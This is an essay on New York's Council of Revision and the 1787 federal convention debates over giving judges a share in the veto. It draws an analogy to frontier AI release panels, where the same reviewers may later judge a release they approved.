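# The council of revision and frontier AI release panels: should those who judge later share in the decision beforehand?

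## The two institutions and the question they share

New York's Council of Revision examined every bill the state legislature passed and could send a bill back before it became law. The governor and the state's senior judges sat on it from 1777 until a state constitutional convention abolished it in 1821. In 1787 the convention that drafted the United States Constitution considered a similar national council four times, and each time the delegates left the veto with the executive alone. One of their objections was that judges who had helped to clear a law might not interpret it fairly in a later lawsuit. The same objection can be raised against the panels of engineers, lawyers and executives who review powerful AI models before release, if the same people must later judge whether a release went wrong.

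### New York's third article

New York wrote its first constitution during the Revolutionary War. A committee of thirteen took on the work on 1 August 1776 with a deadline of 26 August, but did not report until the following March, according to *Introduction to Ratification in New York*, from the Center for the Study of the American Constitution (CSAC) at the University of Wisconsin. The state's revolutionary convention adopted the text on 20 April 1777.

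Most of the new states gave their governors no veto. Debel (1916), in *The Veto Power of the Governor of Illinois*, attributed this to colonial experience, because the governor had been the king's ally while the elected assembly had stood for the people. Of the thirteen original states, only South Carolina, New York and Massachusetts put a veto into their first constitutions, and South Carolina dropped its veto in 1778, after two years. New York's drafters made the governor share the veto.

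Article III of the *Constitution of New York* (1777) made the governor, the chancellor and the judges of the supreme court members of the council of revision. The chancellor ran the court of chancery, which heard equity cases, in which a party typically wants the court to order someone to do or stop doing something rather than pay damages. The supreme court began with three justices, so the council began with five members. The court's first chief justice, John Jay, had been one of the constitution's main drafters.

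The quorum was the governor and any two of the judges. The article let the council object to a bill by majority, and it contained no rule about ties. The governor presided and voted only when the other members split evenly. This made the governor's position weaker than it looks, because the governor could not override a majority of the judges present, whether they wanted to object to a bill or let it pass.

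The council's task was to "revise" bills, which at the time meant to look them over again. It could not amend them. Article III opened by explaining that the council was needed because the legislature might "hastily and unadvisedly" pass laws inconsistent with the spirit of the constitution or with the public good. The spirit of the constitution is at least close to what judges ordinarily deal with, but the public good includes whether a road, a tax or a bank charter is a sensible idea. The operative words were even looser and let the council return any bill that appeared to it "improper" to become law.

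The council had to put its objections in writing and send them with the bill to the house that had originated it. That house had to copy the objections in full into its minutes and reconsider the bill. If two thirds of that house still supported the bill, it went with the objections to the other house, where two thirds of the members present could make it law. A bill the council did not return within ten days also became law, unless the legislature had adjourned and so made the return impossible. In that case the council could return the bill on the first day of the next meeting. Members received no pay for this work, "under any pretence whatever".

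### The national proposal and the Massachusetts alternative

On 29 May 1787, four days after the federal convention reached a quorum in Philadelphia, Edmund Randolph of Virginia read fifteen resolutions that his state's delegation had prepared. Historians call them the Virginia Plan. The original manuscript is lost, and nobody knows who wrote it. CSAC's *The Virginia Plan, 29 May 1787* (2024) reproduces the copy in James Madison's notes, which Max Farrand, editor of the convention's records, judged accurate.

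The eighth resolution proposed a "Council of revision" made up of the national executive and "a convenient number of the National Judiciary". The council would examine every act of the national legislature before it took effect, and its dissent would reject the act unless the legislature passed it again. The sixth resolution would let the national legislature strike down state laws, and the council, unlike New York's, would also examine each of these decisions before it became final. If the council dissented, the state law would survive unless the legislature voted to strike it down again.

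The resolution was much less detailed than New York's article. It did not specify the number of judges, a quorum, a time limit, or grounds for objection, and it did not require objections to be in writing. It even left the convention to decide how large a majority was needed to override the council. So the delegates argued mainly about whether judges should sit on the council at all.

The *Massachusetts Constitution* of 1780 had already given the veto to the governor alone, with no share for judges, but its clause otherwise reads very much like New York's. A bill goes to the governor for "revisal". The governor signs it or returns it with written objections to the house where it began, that house enters the objections on its records, and two thirds of each house can pass the bill regardless. The governor originally had five days to act, rather than New York's ten. Massachusetts also required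 a roll-call vote on any override, with each member's name and vote entered in the public records. The two states make a fairly clean comparison because their procedures are nearly the same and the main difference is who decides.

The federal convention adopted the Massachusetts form. Alexander Hamilton, a New York delegate to the convention, told New York readers so in *Federalist 69*, one of the 1788 newspaper essays defending the new Constitution. He wrote that the president's veto matched the authority of New York's council exactly, except that the president would hold alone the power that New York's governor shared with the chancellor and judges.

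All of these are qualified negatives. "Negative" was the ordinary eighteenth-century word for a veto. A week later, in *The Federalist 73* (1788), Hamilton defined the qualified kind as a power to return a bill with objections, which stops the bill unless two thirds of each house then approve it. An absolute negative is final. The British crown held one, though no monarch had used it since Queen Anne refused a Scottish militia bill in 1707, and South Carolina's short-lived veto of 1776 was also absolute. The strength of a veto is a separate choice from who holds it. James Wilson of Pennsylvania, the most persistent advocate of a national council, at one point wanted the executive and the judges to hold an absolute negative jointly.

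### Three points at which a judge can meet a law

A council of revision is one of several ways to give judges influence over legislation, and much of the dispute in 1787 was about how it would fit with the others.

Those who review a bill before enactment need no lawsuit or injured party, and they can object on any ground their constitution allows. In a veto message from New York's council of revision, George Clinton, the state's first governor, explained the rejection of a bill that would have given both legislative and executive powers to a council of safety. The council of revision objected to the delegation itself, without having to wait for the council of safety to arrest someone or seize property.

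Judicial review comes later and is narrower. When one side in a dispute relies on a statute that conflicts with the constitution, the court refuses to apply the statute. A foolish law survives if it breaks no constitutional rule. The practice was new in 1787, but the delegates knew of it. In *Records of the Federal Convention*, Madison reports that Elbridge Gerry of Massachusetts told the delegates on 4 June that judges in some states "had actually set aside laws" as unconstitutional, and that the public had generally approved. Gerry argued that judges should be left out of the council because they already had this check of their own.

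An advisory opinion is a judge's answer to a legal question outside any lawsuit, usually at the request of the executive or the legislature. It may come before a bill passes, as a council's review does, but the judges get no vote on the bill. Massachusetts kept its judges out of the veto but gave the other branches this way to consult them. The clause in the University of Chicago Press's *Massachusetts Constitution of 1780* lets each house, and the governor with the governor's council, require the supreme court's justices to give opinions on "important questions of law, and upon solemn occasions".

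The power is still in use. In March 2026 the state senate sent the justices five questions about a proposal, put forward by voters, to open most records of the legislature and the governor's office to the public. The Massachusetts Supreme Judicial Court answered two of them on 27 April in its *Opinion of the Justices to the Senate* (2026), saying that the proposal was a law rather than an internal rule of the legislature, and that it did not concern the powers of the courts in a way that would bar voters from proposing it. Both answers addressed whether the measure was properly before the senate, with a vote due by early May. The other three questions were whether the measure, once enacted, would violate the state constitution. The justices declined to answer those in the abstract and left them for "a future, concrete dispute".

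That refusal contrasts with the practice in New York, where a member of the Council of Revision who thought a bill unconstitutional had ten days to object. If he waited until somebody sued, he would let the bill become law in the meantime. The Massachusetts justices could help with the part the senate needed at once and keep an open mind on the rest, or at least avoid committing themselves.

### Releasing a frontier AI model

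A frontier AI model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability that any developer has reached. It consists of a large set of numbers, called weights, which a company adjusts by training on text, computer code and other data. A single model can write software, answer medical questions or carry out a long task on a computer with little supervision. Its developers cannot tell how it will behave by inspecting the weights, so they run tests, including whether it could help someone break into computer networks or make a biological weapon, how often it acts against its instructions, and how easily users can get around its safeguards. They must decide whether to release the model, to whom, with what filters and monitoring, and whether to keep it on the company's own servers or publish the weights for anyone to download. A company can alter or withdraw a model that it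 runs itself, but it cannot recall weights that other people have copied. Many developers publish a safety framework, which sets out the tests and safeguards a model needs before release, and have a release panel, which reviews the results and either makes the decision or advises the executives who do.

### Judging what one has already cleared

Rufus King of Massachusetts seconded Gerry's motion on 4 June. According to Madison's record, he argued that judges ought to be able to interpret a law when it came before them "free from the bias of having participated in its formation". Nine months later, Hamilton warned New Yorkers of an "improper bias" in judges who had already given an opinion on the bill.

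Suppose New York's council lets a bill pass in March, and in October a merchant ruined by the new act argues in the supreme court that it violates the constitution. The judge who raised no objection in March must now say whether that was a mistake, and is drawn toward upholding the act. Now suppose the council did object and the legislature overrode it. The judge's written objections are in the legislature's minutes, where the merchant's lawyer can quote them, and the judge is drawn toward reading the act narrowly or refusing to apply it. Under the ten-day rule, a bill could also become law because the council did nothing, and then it is hard to say whether the judge had a previous opinion at all.

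The worry applies even to an honest judge. Part of it is psychological, because people may not be able to reopen a question they have settled. The other part is that the merchant may have fair grounds to doubt the court's neutrality, whatever the judge privately thinks. Lawyers treat this second problem as a defect in the arrangement itself, which can exist even when every ruling is correct.

New York's drafters had seen part of the difficulty. Their constitution also provided for a high court to try impeachments and correct the errors of lower courts, made up of the senate's president, the senators, the chancellor and the supreme court justices. CSAC notes that the chancellor and the justices could not sit there on appeals from their own courts. But a justice who had approved a bill could still interpret it later. Most of the high court's members were senators, some of whom would have voted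 for the statutes in dispute.

A release panel can face the same problem. In the spring, a reviewer recommends releasing a model. In the autumn, reports arrive that people are using it to do harm, and the company asks the same reviewer whether the tests missed something and whether the model should stay available. Unlike the New York judges, the reviewer works for the company whose product is in question. But the reviewer also knows more about the model than almost anyone who could take over the job, just as the judges on the council knew the law better than the governor did. Excluding such people from either decision loses knowledge that could help prevent the harm beforehand or explain it afterwards. Both institutions therefore raise the question of whether someone who helped to approve a thing can later judge it fairly and, if not, which of the two jobs that person should give up.

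## The case for joining judges to the executive

The delegates who wanted judges on a national council admitted that reviewing a bill might bias a judge who later had to interpret it, but they thought the good that judges could do before a law took effect outweighed any loss of neutrality afterwards. Madison of Virginia said that the objection "had some weight". Wilson said that the plan's advantages would outweigh the harm even if a judge's earlier opinion did colour later rulings.

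On 6 June 1787 and again on 21 July, Wilson moved to give judges a share in the veto, and Madison seconded him both times. George Mason of Virginia and Oliver Ellsworth of Connecticut spoke for the July motion. On 15 August Madison moved a new version that he had designed, and Wilson seconded it.

Madison had liked the idea for at least two years. In *To Caleb Wallace* (1785), his August reply to Wallace's request for advice on a constitution for Kentucky, he approved of New York's council and wrote that the state's "most intelligent citizens" considered it a valuable safeguard for public interests and private rights. This praise was secondhand, and Madison mentioned no bill that the council had stopped.

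### Bad laws that break no constitutional rule

Gerry had argued that judges needed no share in the veto because they could already refuse to apply an unconstitutional law. Wilson granted that courts had this power but replied that it did not go far enough. As Madison recorded the speech of 21 July, Wilson said that laws might be unjust, unwise, dangerous or even destructive "and yet not be so unconstitutional" that judges could refuse to give them effect. Mason made the same point, saying that judges could declare an unconstitutional law void but would have to give every other law "a free course", however oppressive.

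Gouverneur Morris of Pennsylvania also wanted a strong check on the legislature, to guard against laws that issued paper money, gave gifts to the people or cancelled debts. Suppose a legislature lets debtors repay their debts in paper notes that have lost half their value, and a lender sues for the other half. If the constitution does not forbid this, the judge must rule for the debtor, even if the judge thinks the law is little better than theft. On a council of revision, the same judge could have objected to the bill for that reason, and the legislature would have needed a larger majority to pass it.

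Courts also act late against laws that they can strike down. A month after the convention ended, Madison wrote in *James Madison to Thomas Jefferson* (1787) that it was "more convenient to prevent the passage of a law" than to declare it void later, particularly when the people it injured might be unable to carry an appeal to the highest court. He was defending another of his lost proposals, a national veto over state laws, but the reasoning applies to national laws as well, at least where the injured people are poor or the harm is hard to undo.

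Mason expected the council to prevent some bad bills without having to object to them, because it would discourage "demagogues" from trying to pass them. Wilson had argued on 4 June that an executive veto would have the same effect. This may well be right, but it is hard to test, because a council that deterred every bad bill would have none to veto.

The argument so far establishes that somebody should be able to stop a bad law that is constitutional, but not that judges should. Opponents said that judges had no special knowledge of policy. Mason answered that judges were in the habit of considering laws "in their true principles, and in all their consequences". That fairly describes a judge who has seen hundreds of statutes applied to actual people, but it is less convincing for a new tax or a treaty that nobody has yet litigated.

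### An executive too weak to refuse alone

The convention had already decided to give the executive a veto, but Madison doubted that an elected executive would dare to use it. In his *Speech in the Federal Convention on the Revisionary Power* (1787), given on 6 June, he argued that a hereditary king has a rank that everyone accepts, great wealth, and a personal interest in the country that his family will go on ruling. An elected executive is one citizen among many, whom "disappointed competitors" will envy and attack. Madison had said two days earlier that even the king of Great Britain could not hold out against both houses of Parliament if they were unanimous and eager. A republican executive would be much less able to resist the legislature.

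Madison also worried about the opposite failure. An executive who holds office for a few years and then returns to private life has no permanent stake in the nation, and a foreign government might be able to bribe such a person cheaply. The executive therefore needed "being controuled as well as supported". Judges could support an executive who had good reasons for refusing a bill, and they would notice one who had corrupt reasons.

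The strength of this argument depends on who chooses the executive. In mid-August the draft constitution still had Congress electing the president, and Morris predicted that the legislature would "contrive to soften down the President". A president who vetoed a bill would have been defying the people who had elected him. By 12 September the convention had changed the method of election and shortened the term from seven years to four. Madison mentioned both changes that day but still thought the veto needed strengthening. Even so, the new method of election removed one of the better reasons for bringing in the judges, although one person would still have had difficulty standing against two houses.

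On 21 July Morris said he was "extremely apprehensive" that the judges' added firmness would not make up for the executive's weakness, and in August he suggested an absolute veto instead. Other delegates complained that sharing the veto would make it harder to hold the executive responsible. Wilson answered that responsibility mattered for the executive's own duties, whereas reviewing bills was an "extraneous" task given to the office for other purposes. He did not explain why voters would care less about who had blocked a law than about who had carried one out.

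### Better-drafted laws

On 21 July Madison told the convention that judges would help the legislature to write laws that were consistent, concise, clear and technically correct, qualities he called "shamefully wanting in our republican Codes". The historian Jack Rakove, in *James Madison and the Judicial Power*, connects this complaint with Madison's April 1787 memorandum on the faults of American government. State legislatures, made up mostly of amateurs, were passing so many laws so quickly that they repealed or replaced some of them before anyone had tried them.

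Ellsworth thought judges would bring a systematic knowledge of existing law, which the executive could not always be expected to have. He expected that bills would often raise questions about the law of nations, the rules that govern dealings between states, and said that on these "the Judges alone will have competent information".

A veto is an awkward way to correct poor drafting. None of the motions let the judges rewrite a bill. They could have objected that two clauses conflicted or that an important word had no settled meaning, and the legislature could then have corrected the fault and passed the bill again. Legislators might also have drafted more carefully if they knew judges would read their work. But vetoing a useful bill over clumsy wording delays its benefits, and an adviser could have caught the same fault before the bill passed.

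In the 1785 letter, Madison had also described such an alternative, a standing committee of a few skilled people who would draft bills for the legislature and be barred from every other office, so that nobody need fear their influence. He liked the suggestion enough to consider proposing it to Virginia's assembly. Gerry recommended something similar on 21 July when he argued for leaving the judges out. The drafting argument is therefore a good case for expert help but does little to justify giving the experts a vote. Rakove thinks the argument has lost its force anyway, because Congress now has professional members and large staffs.

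### Sharing the veto to keep powers separate

Several delegates objected that judges who helped to make laws would be mixing powers that a free government keeps apart. Madison replied that sharing the veto would help protect that separation. Declaring the three departments separate in a constitution was not enough, he said, because experience in the states had shown that legislatures tend to absorb all power "into [their] vortex". The executive and the judges needed a way to resist, and a share in the veto would give them one.

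He also argued that his opponents were inconsistent, because they accepted an executive veto, which is itself a share in making laws. If giving judges a share violated the separation of powers, so did giving one to the executive, and the convention ought to drop the veto entirely. British practice did not support the objectors either, although they had taken the principle from Britain. The king could refuse any bill, judges attended the legislature and advised the executive, and the House of Lords was both a legislative chamber and the highest court.

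Wilson added that the departments could act on the same matter so long as they acted separately, as the two houses of a legislature do when each votes on a bill. Morris compared the three departments to neighbours with separate farms, and argued that letting each neighbour defend his own farm against the others does not merge the farms.

Both comparisons are good, but they fit a council rather badly because its executive and judges vote together instead of acting separately, and the larger group can outvote the smaller. Nathaniel Gorham of Massachusetts warned that the judges, being more numerous, could "sacrifice" the executive they were supposed to protect. Wilson replied that the details could include a voting rule to prevent this, but did not propose one. Morris's neighbours would each have their own fence, and Madison proposed something much closer to that in August.

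### The August design

On 15 August Madison moved that every act should go separately to the executive and to the supreme court's judges before it became law. Overriding their objections would take two thirds of each house if one of them objected, and three quarters if both did. Madison later described this plan to Jefferson as "the idea of some", and did not mention that he had made the motion.

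The Constitution gave the first House of Representatives 65 members and the Senate 26, two for each of the thirteen states. The thresholds below assume that every member is present and voting.

| Who objects | Votes needed in a House of 65 | Votes needed in a Senate of 26 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 33 | 14 |
| The executive or the judges | 44 | 18 |
| Both | 49 | 20 |

A single objection raises the number of votes needed to pass a bill by eleven in the House and four in the Senate. An objection from the other department adds only five and two more. Madison records Morris citing the same differences of five and two on 12 September, when the delegates were debating whether overriding the president alone should take two thirds or three quarters. The effect of the second objection looks larger when measured by the votes needed to stop the bill, which fall from 22 representatives or 9 senators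 to 17 representatives or 7 senators.

Daniel Carroll of Maryland pointed out that the convention had set the quorum at a bare majority, so 17 representatives and 8 senators could pass a bill if only a quorum attended. If an override also counted only the members present, it would then take 22 representatives and 10 senators to overcome one objection, and 25 and 11 to overcome two. The motion referred to two thirds or three quarters "of each House" without specifying whether that meant all members or only those present.

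The design dealt with Gorham's worry, because the judges could no longer outvote the executive. It also let the public see who had objected. But it gave the judges a veto as strong as the president's, which they could use even against a bill he wanted. Gerry dismissed the motion as a repeat of what the convention had already refused, and most state delegations voted against it.

John Francis Mercer of Maryland "heartily approved" of giving judges a share in the veto because he did not believe they should be able to declare a law void in court. Wilson and Mason wanted judges to have both powers. Mercer wanted legislatures to take great care over a law before passing it, and after that he wanted the law to be "uncontroulable". Under his arrangement, the judges would raise every objection at the start, and once the legislature had answered or overridden them, a court would apply the law as it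 stood.

Mercer's remark impressed John Dickinson of Delaware, who in June had opposed putting judges on the council. He agreed that courts should not be able to set laws aside, but Madison's motion had just failed, and Dickinson was "at a loss what expedient to substitute".

### Madison's calculation about bias

On 6 June, Madison answered the objection about bias by arguing that bias would rarely matter. He estimated that a judge would have been consulted on only a small proportion of the laws that came before him. Only a small part of those laws would be ambiguous enough "to leave room for his prepossessions", and only a few cases would arise under the ambiguous passages in a judge's lifetime.

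He offered no figures, so the ones here are invented. Suppose a judge decides 2,000 cases in a career, involving 1,000 different laws, and reviewed 100 of those laws as bills. If one in twenty of the reviewed laws contains a seriously ambiguous passage, there are 5 such passages. If each produces two cases, that makes 10 of the judge's 2,000 cases.

1,000 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 2 = 10 cases

Ten cases out of 2,000 is half of one per cent, and the judge's earlier opinion would not decide all ten. If it decided one in five, sitting on the council would lead the judge to two wrong judgments in a lifetime. Madison would weigh these against every bill that the judge had improved or stopped.

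The multiplication is correct, but the conclusion holds only if the affected cases are no more likely than others to reach a court and no more important when they do. Neither is safe to assume. People seldom pay lawyers to argue about a passage whose meaning is plain, so ambiguous laws produce more than their share of lawsuits. If each ambiguous passage led to twenty cases instead of two, the total would be 100, or five per cent of the judge's work. Importance is harder to quantify, but one ruling on whether Congress may charter a national bank could outweigh a hundred rulings on unpaid customs duties. A judge in the council is also likely to have formed a strong opinion on a bill that raises such a question.

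Madison's assumption that a judge would have reviewed only a small proportion of the laws that came before him is also doubtful. The proposed council was to examine every act of a national legislature that had not yet passed any, so a judge who served on it from the beginning would in time have reviewed almost every federal statute that came to court. The proportion could stay small if most of a judge's cases involved other law, such as state law, or if only some judges reviewed bills and the rest heard the cases. The June and July motions did not rule out the second arrangement, and June's provided for only "a convenient number" of judges. The August motion made it difficult, at least in the supreme court, because it sent every act to that court's judges as a body. If the judge in the example had reviewed 80 per cent of the laws instead of 10, the result would be 80 cases instead of 10.

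The calculation looks more fragile in light of Madison's observations on Jefferson's draft constitution for Virginia, written in October 1788, sixteen months after the June speech, and printed in *The Writings, vol. 5 (1787-1790)*. Madison disliked the draft's plan for a court of appeals because experience had shown that members of such courts were "always warped" by attachment to the courts they came from, and even more by having already decided the case under appeal. He thought the only real cure was to appoint separate judges, and he rejected expense as an objection.

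This is consistent with what Madison had told the convention. A judge who hears an appeal from his own decision faces his earlier opinion every time, whereas Madison estimated that a member of the council would rarely face his. But it suggests that he did not expect judges to overcome the bias when it arose. His defence of the council had to rest almost entirely on how rarely that would happen.

### From unwise laws to unconstitutional ones

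In the same observations, Madison proposed his August design again, this time for Virginia. Bills would go separately to the executive and the judges, and each house would need a two-thirds vote to override an objection from one of them, or three quarters to override both. He still wanted a check on hasty or unjust laws as well as unconstitutional ones.

He now added a rule for constitutional objections. If either department protested that a bill violated the constitution, the bill would have to wait, even after an override, until voters had elected a new House of Delegates, the lower house of Virginia's legislature. Both houses would then have to pass it again by the same two thirds or three quarters. After that, neither the judges nor the executive could call the law unconstitutional and invalid.

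This was very close to Mercer's bargain. Madison reasoned that courts are usually the last to apply a constitution, so they settle what it means by refusing to carry out a law. That put judges above the legislature in practice, which he thought nobody had intended and which "can never be proper". His plan gave judges a stronger voice early on and gave the legislature the final say after an election. It would also have avoided the worst form of the bias problem, because no judge who had cleared a bill as constitutional would later have had to decide in court whether that had been a mistake. The judge would still have had to interpret the law's ambiguous passages.

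In *James Madison to James Monroe* (1817), Madison recalled the convention's attempts to give judges a qualified veto. He wrote that such a control, "restricted to Constitutional points", would have made the rules for interpreting the Constitution more stable and "precluded the question of a Judiciary annulment of Legislative Acts". A commentary on the website The Constitutionalist, *July 21*, calls this a significant shift, since Madison had placed no such limit on the judges in July 1787. He may have misremembered the old proposal or, more probably, been describing a version he had come to prefer.

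The narrower plan keeps judges to legal questions, which mostly answers the complaint that they know nothing special about policy. Rakove thinks a moderate form of it might still be useful, because judges who gave their views before enactment could prevent some of the constitutional disputes that follow a major statute. He notes that constitutional courts in other countries often review laws in advance. But the restriction gives up the argument at the centre of Wilson and Mason's case, because judges who may object only to unconstitutional bills cannot help the lender whose loan is repaid in worthless paper.

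It would also have denied some people with a constitutional complaint a remedy in court. As The Constitutionalist observes, Congress could have enacted a law over the judges' objections. Some defects are also very hard to see until a law is applied. If a merchant discovered in October that an act passed in March had taken his property in a way the constitution forbade, a court that could no longer annul the act would have to enforce it against him, even if nobody had thought of his case in March.

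## The case for keeping judges out, and why the convention rejected the council

On 21 July, John Rutledge of South Carolina told the convention that judges were "of all men the most unfit" for a revisionary council, because they should never give an opinion on a law until it came before them in court. Ten other delegates spoke at various times against the council, or against giving judges a share in the veto. Their objections varied, and some conflict with each other.

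### Bias from having helped to form a law

King raised this objection on 4 June, and delegates returned to it in July and August. On 21 July, Caleb Strong of Massachusetts said that the power to make laws should stay separate from the power to interpret them, because judges "might be influenced by the part they had taken". Gorham said the same day that judges should bring no "prepossessions" to a law. On 15 August, Charles Pinckney of South Carolina warned that reviewing bills would give a "previous tincture" to judges' opinions.

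Strong's objection depends on a prediction about how judges will behave, so it would not apply to a judge who really could start afresh. Rutledge's rule is stricter because it applies as soon as a judge gives an opinion, whether or not that opinion later affects a ruling. It therefore also protects litigants from facing a court already on record against them.

King and Strong both spoke as if the judges would help write the laws. A council that could only object to finished bills would have given them a smaller part, and a judge who let a dull bill pass might have no stake in it. But the bias matters most when the judge had thought hard about the bill, and King seems to have had the most serious cases in mind. Brogdon (2017), in *Political Jurisprudence and the Role of the Supreme Court*, cites another delegate's notes of the 4 June speech, in which King adds that judges will "no doubt stop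 the operation" of laws that conflict with the constitution. A judge who had cleared such a law in council would have to admit a mistake before stopping it in court.

Madison and Wilson replied that the bias would seldom matter, or that the council's benefits would outweigh it. Neither claimed that a judge could simply put an earlier opinion aside.

### What judges know and what the veto is for

Gerry said on 4 June that judging the policy of public measures was "quite foreign" to a judge's office. Gorham agreed that judges had no particular knowledge of policy. Luther Martin of Maryland added on 21 July that judges could not be presumed to understand people or legislative business better than the legislature did. Mason replied that judges were used to tracing the consequences of laws, but this only partly answered the objection.

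Gerry also disagreed with the council's supporters about the purpose of a veto. On 21 July he said that it existed "merely to secure the Executive department" against the legislature. On that view, the executive knows best which of its powers are under attack, and a judge's opinion on paper money is irrelevant. Gorham pointed out that English judges had no veto to protect them, yet nobody invaded their jurisdiction. Gerry trusted the people's representatives to guard the people's rights and did not want to make "Statesmen of the Judges".

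Mason disagreed, expecting the veto to do even more good by stopping unjust laws than by protecting the executive. Gerry himself had recognised that use of the veto on 4 June, when he objected that a power only to suspend laws would not serve the "salutary purpose of checking unjust or unwise ones". By September Gerry was again calling self-defence the veto's primary object, and Madison again replied that it was meant both to protect the executive and to prevent unjust laws.

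This disagreement affects most of the others. Adding judges needs a special justification if the veto exists to protect one branch of government. But if it exists to stop bad laws in general, it should go to people who would recognise a bad law and dare to refuse it, and judges are at least candidates.

### Two chances to stop one law

Martin observed that judges already had one negative, because they could refuse in court to apply an unconstitutional law. He said they would have "a double negative" if they also shared the executive's veto.

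Mason answered that courts could stop only unconstitutional laws. This answer works for the lender repaid in worthless paper money, because a vote in council would be the judges' only chance to stop the law that allowed it. But suppose the council objects that a bill is unconstitutional, and two thirds of each house pass it anyway. When a lawsuit follows, the same judges can refuse to apply the act, so the two-thirds vote gains the legislature very little. Mason did not address this overlap. Mercer's proposal to end judicial review would have removed it, but would also have removed the courts' later check on unconstitutional laws.

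Martin also argued that the supreme court needed the people's confidence and would soon lose it if judges had to spend their time "remonstrating agst. popular measures". This objection is hard to answer because Morris himself expected the bad laws he had in mind to be popular at times. A council that did its work well would therefore have opposed some laws that many people wanted, and its judges would then have asked the same people to accept their rulings in court. None of the replies that Madison recorded addressed this problem.

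In August, Pinckney and Roger Sherman of Connecticut objected that judges would become partisans. Pinckney thought interfering in legislation would "involve them in parties", and Sherman disapproved of their "meddling in politics". Unlike Martin, who worried about how the public would see the judges, they worried about what the work would do to the judges themselves. Nobody answered them on the floor either, and Sherman spoke only after the motion had failed.

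### Who answers for a refusal

On 6 June, Gerry said that an executive standing alone would be more impartial than one "covered by the sanction & seduced by the sophistry of the Judges". He worried that an executive with a bad reason for a veto could hide behind the judges' approval, and that clever judges could talk an executive into vetoing a bill he had no wish to veto.

King argued that if the convention had voted for a single executive so that people would know whom to hold responsible, the same reason applied to the veto. Dickinson ranked responsibility above secrecy, vigour and speed, and thought the executive would keep it only by acting "singly". Wilson replied that this kind of responsibility belonged to executive duties and not to the review of bills.

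Two days earlier, Benjamin Franklin had told the convention about the governor of colonial Pennsylvania. He said the governor used his veto to extort money, until it became normal to present payment orders in his favour along with the bills awaiting his signature. Franklin thought a veto would be "less objectionable" if the executive had a council, though he did not ask for judges on it. Wilson pointed out that the new executive's salary would be fixed. Still, the story counts against Gerry's belief that a person acting alone would be more impartial, because the governor extorted money even though everyone in Pennsylvania knew he was responsible for the refusals.

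On 21 July Gerry also predicted that the executive and the judges would form "an offensive and defensive alliance" against the legislature. Gorham predicted nearly the reverse, that the judges would outnumber the executive and could sacrifice him. Wilson argued that the proposal could not be open to both objections. But each could hold at a different time, since a forceful president might win the judges over and a weak one might lose every vote to them.

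Martin had asked how the judges would vote and in what proportion. The August motion, reproduced in full in Alderfer's *CC Day 61*, resolved this by counting an objection by "a majority of the judges" as a single objection from the court. It left most of the other objections to including judges unresolved.

### Advice without a vote, or no check at all

Several opponents were willing to let the executive seek advice. Gorham would at most have authorised him to ask the judges for opinions. Pinckney had once wanted the heads of the main departments on the council, but gave up the idea because the executive could consult them whenever he liked. Rutledge, who held that judges should stay silent, said the executive could consult the officers of state, such as those for war and finance.

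On 20 August Pinckney proposed a clause, worded much like the one in Massachusetts, that would have let the executive and each branch of the legislature require advisory opinions from the supreme court. Madison records in *Monday, August 20* that the convention sent it to a committee without debate. Five days earlier, Pinckney had objected that reviewing bills would colour the judges' opinions, and an advisory opinion on a bill could do the same. He may have thought that answering a legal question was safer than voting on a policy, but he did not say so.

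Morris offered a different plan the same day, and Pinckney seconded it. The chief justice would have sat with the heads of five departments in a Council of State, and would have recommended changes to the laws. The president could have asked for the members' written opinions, but would always have been free to ignore them. The plan would have left responsibility with the president while giving him a judge's advice.

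The convention adopted neither plan. According to the Heritage Foundation's *Essay No. 104*, Morris gave the reasoning of a committee that had considered a council for the president on 7 September. He said that a president who persuaded his council to agree to "his wrong measures" would "acquire their protection for them". Gerry had made much the same point about judges in June. The Constitution instead lets the president require written opinions from the heads of the executive departments, on matters within their own duties. It gives judges no such advisory role, though some of the council's opponents had been willing to give them one. Akhil Amar, in *Some Opinions on the Opinions Clause*, reads the clause as a deliberate limit on the president, who, unlike an English king, could not compel judges to serve as a privy council.

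Gunning Bedford of Delaware opposed any outside check on the legislature. He thought the constitution need only mark the boundaries of legislative power, because the people's representatives were the best judges of the people's interests and the two houses would control each other. Hugh Williamson of North Carolina suggested on 6 June that every act should require a two-thirds vote of the legislature, which would have made a veto unnecessary. The convention adopted neither idea. Morris argued on 21 July that a check would be unnecessary unless legislators pushed bad laws, in which case it would have to be strong.

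### The four votes

Each state delegation cast one vote, and a delegation that split evenly counted for neither side. The convention's decisions on the council, as Madison recorded them, were these:

| Date | Question | Yes | No | Divided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 June | Give the executive alone a veto that two thirds of each house can override | 8: Massachusetts, New York, Pennsylvania, Delaware, Virginia, North Carolina, South Carolina, Georgia | 2: Connecticut, Maryland | None |
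| 6 June | Add "a convenient number" of national judges | 3: Connecticut, New York, Virginia | 8: Massachusetts, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, Delaware, Maryland, North Carolina, South Carolina, Georgia | None |
| 21 July | Join the supreme court's judges to the executive in the veto | 3: Connecticut, Maryland, Virginia | 4: Massachusetts, Delaware, North Carolina, South Carolina | 2: Pennsylvania, Georgia |
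| 15 August | Send every bill separately to the president and the supreme court's judges | 3: Delaware, Maryland, Virginia | 8: New Hampshire, Massachusetts, Connecticut, New Jersey, Pennsylvania, North Carolina, South Carolina, Georgia | None |

The 4 June result is a poor measure of opposition to judges. The states were voting both on whether there should be a veto and on who should hold it, so a delegation like Connecticut's, where Sherman disliked letting one man stop "the will of the whole", could vote no without wanting judges involved. Earlier that day the states had voted by only six to four to set the council clause aside and take up Gerry's alternative. Delaware and Virginia opposed setting it aside, but voted for Gerry's motion once it was the proposal before them.

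The council came closest to success in the July vote. *Saturday July 21 1787*, a narrative of that day's debate, calls the vote surprisingly close. If one delegate in Pennsylvania and one in Georgia had switched to yes, the motion would have passed by five to four. The August defeat was larger partly because New Hampshire and New Jersey, which had cast no votes on 21 July, both voted no. Pennsylvania and Georgia also moved from divided to no, and Connecticut from yes to no, while Delaware moved from no to yes.

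Virginia was the only state that voted to include the judges all three times. Pennsylvania never did, although its delegate Wilson moved or seconded every motion. Maryland supported the July motion even though its delegate Martin had just made one of the longer speeches against it. A delegate's speech therefore does not reliably indicate how even his own state voted.

### Hamilton's two reasons

Hamilton had to explain the convention's choice to New Yorkers, whose state had the kind of council the convention had rejected. In Federalist 73 he praised the New York veto, saying the council had used it freely and often with success. He added that some violent opponents had become admirers, and named Abraham Yates, who was also a critic of the proposed federal Constitution. He then wrote that "two strong reasons may be imagined" for following Massachusetts instead.

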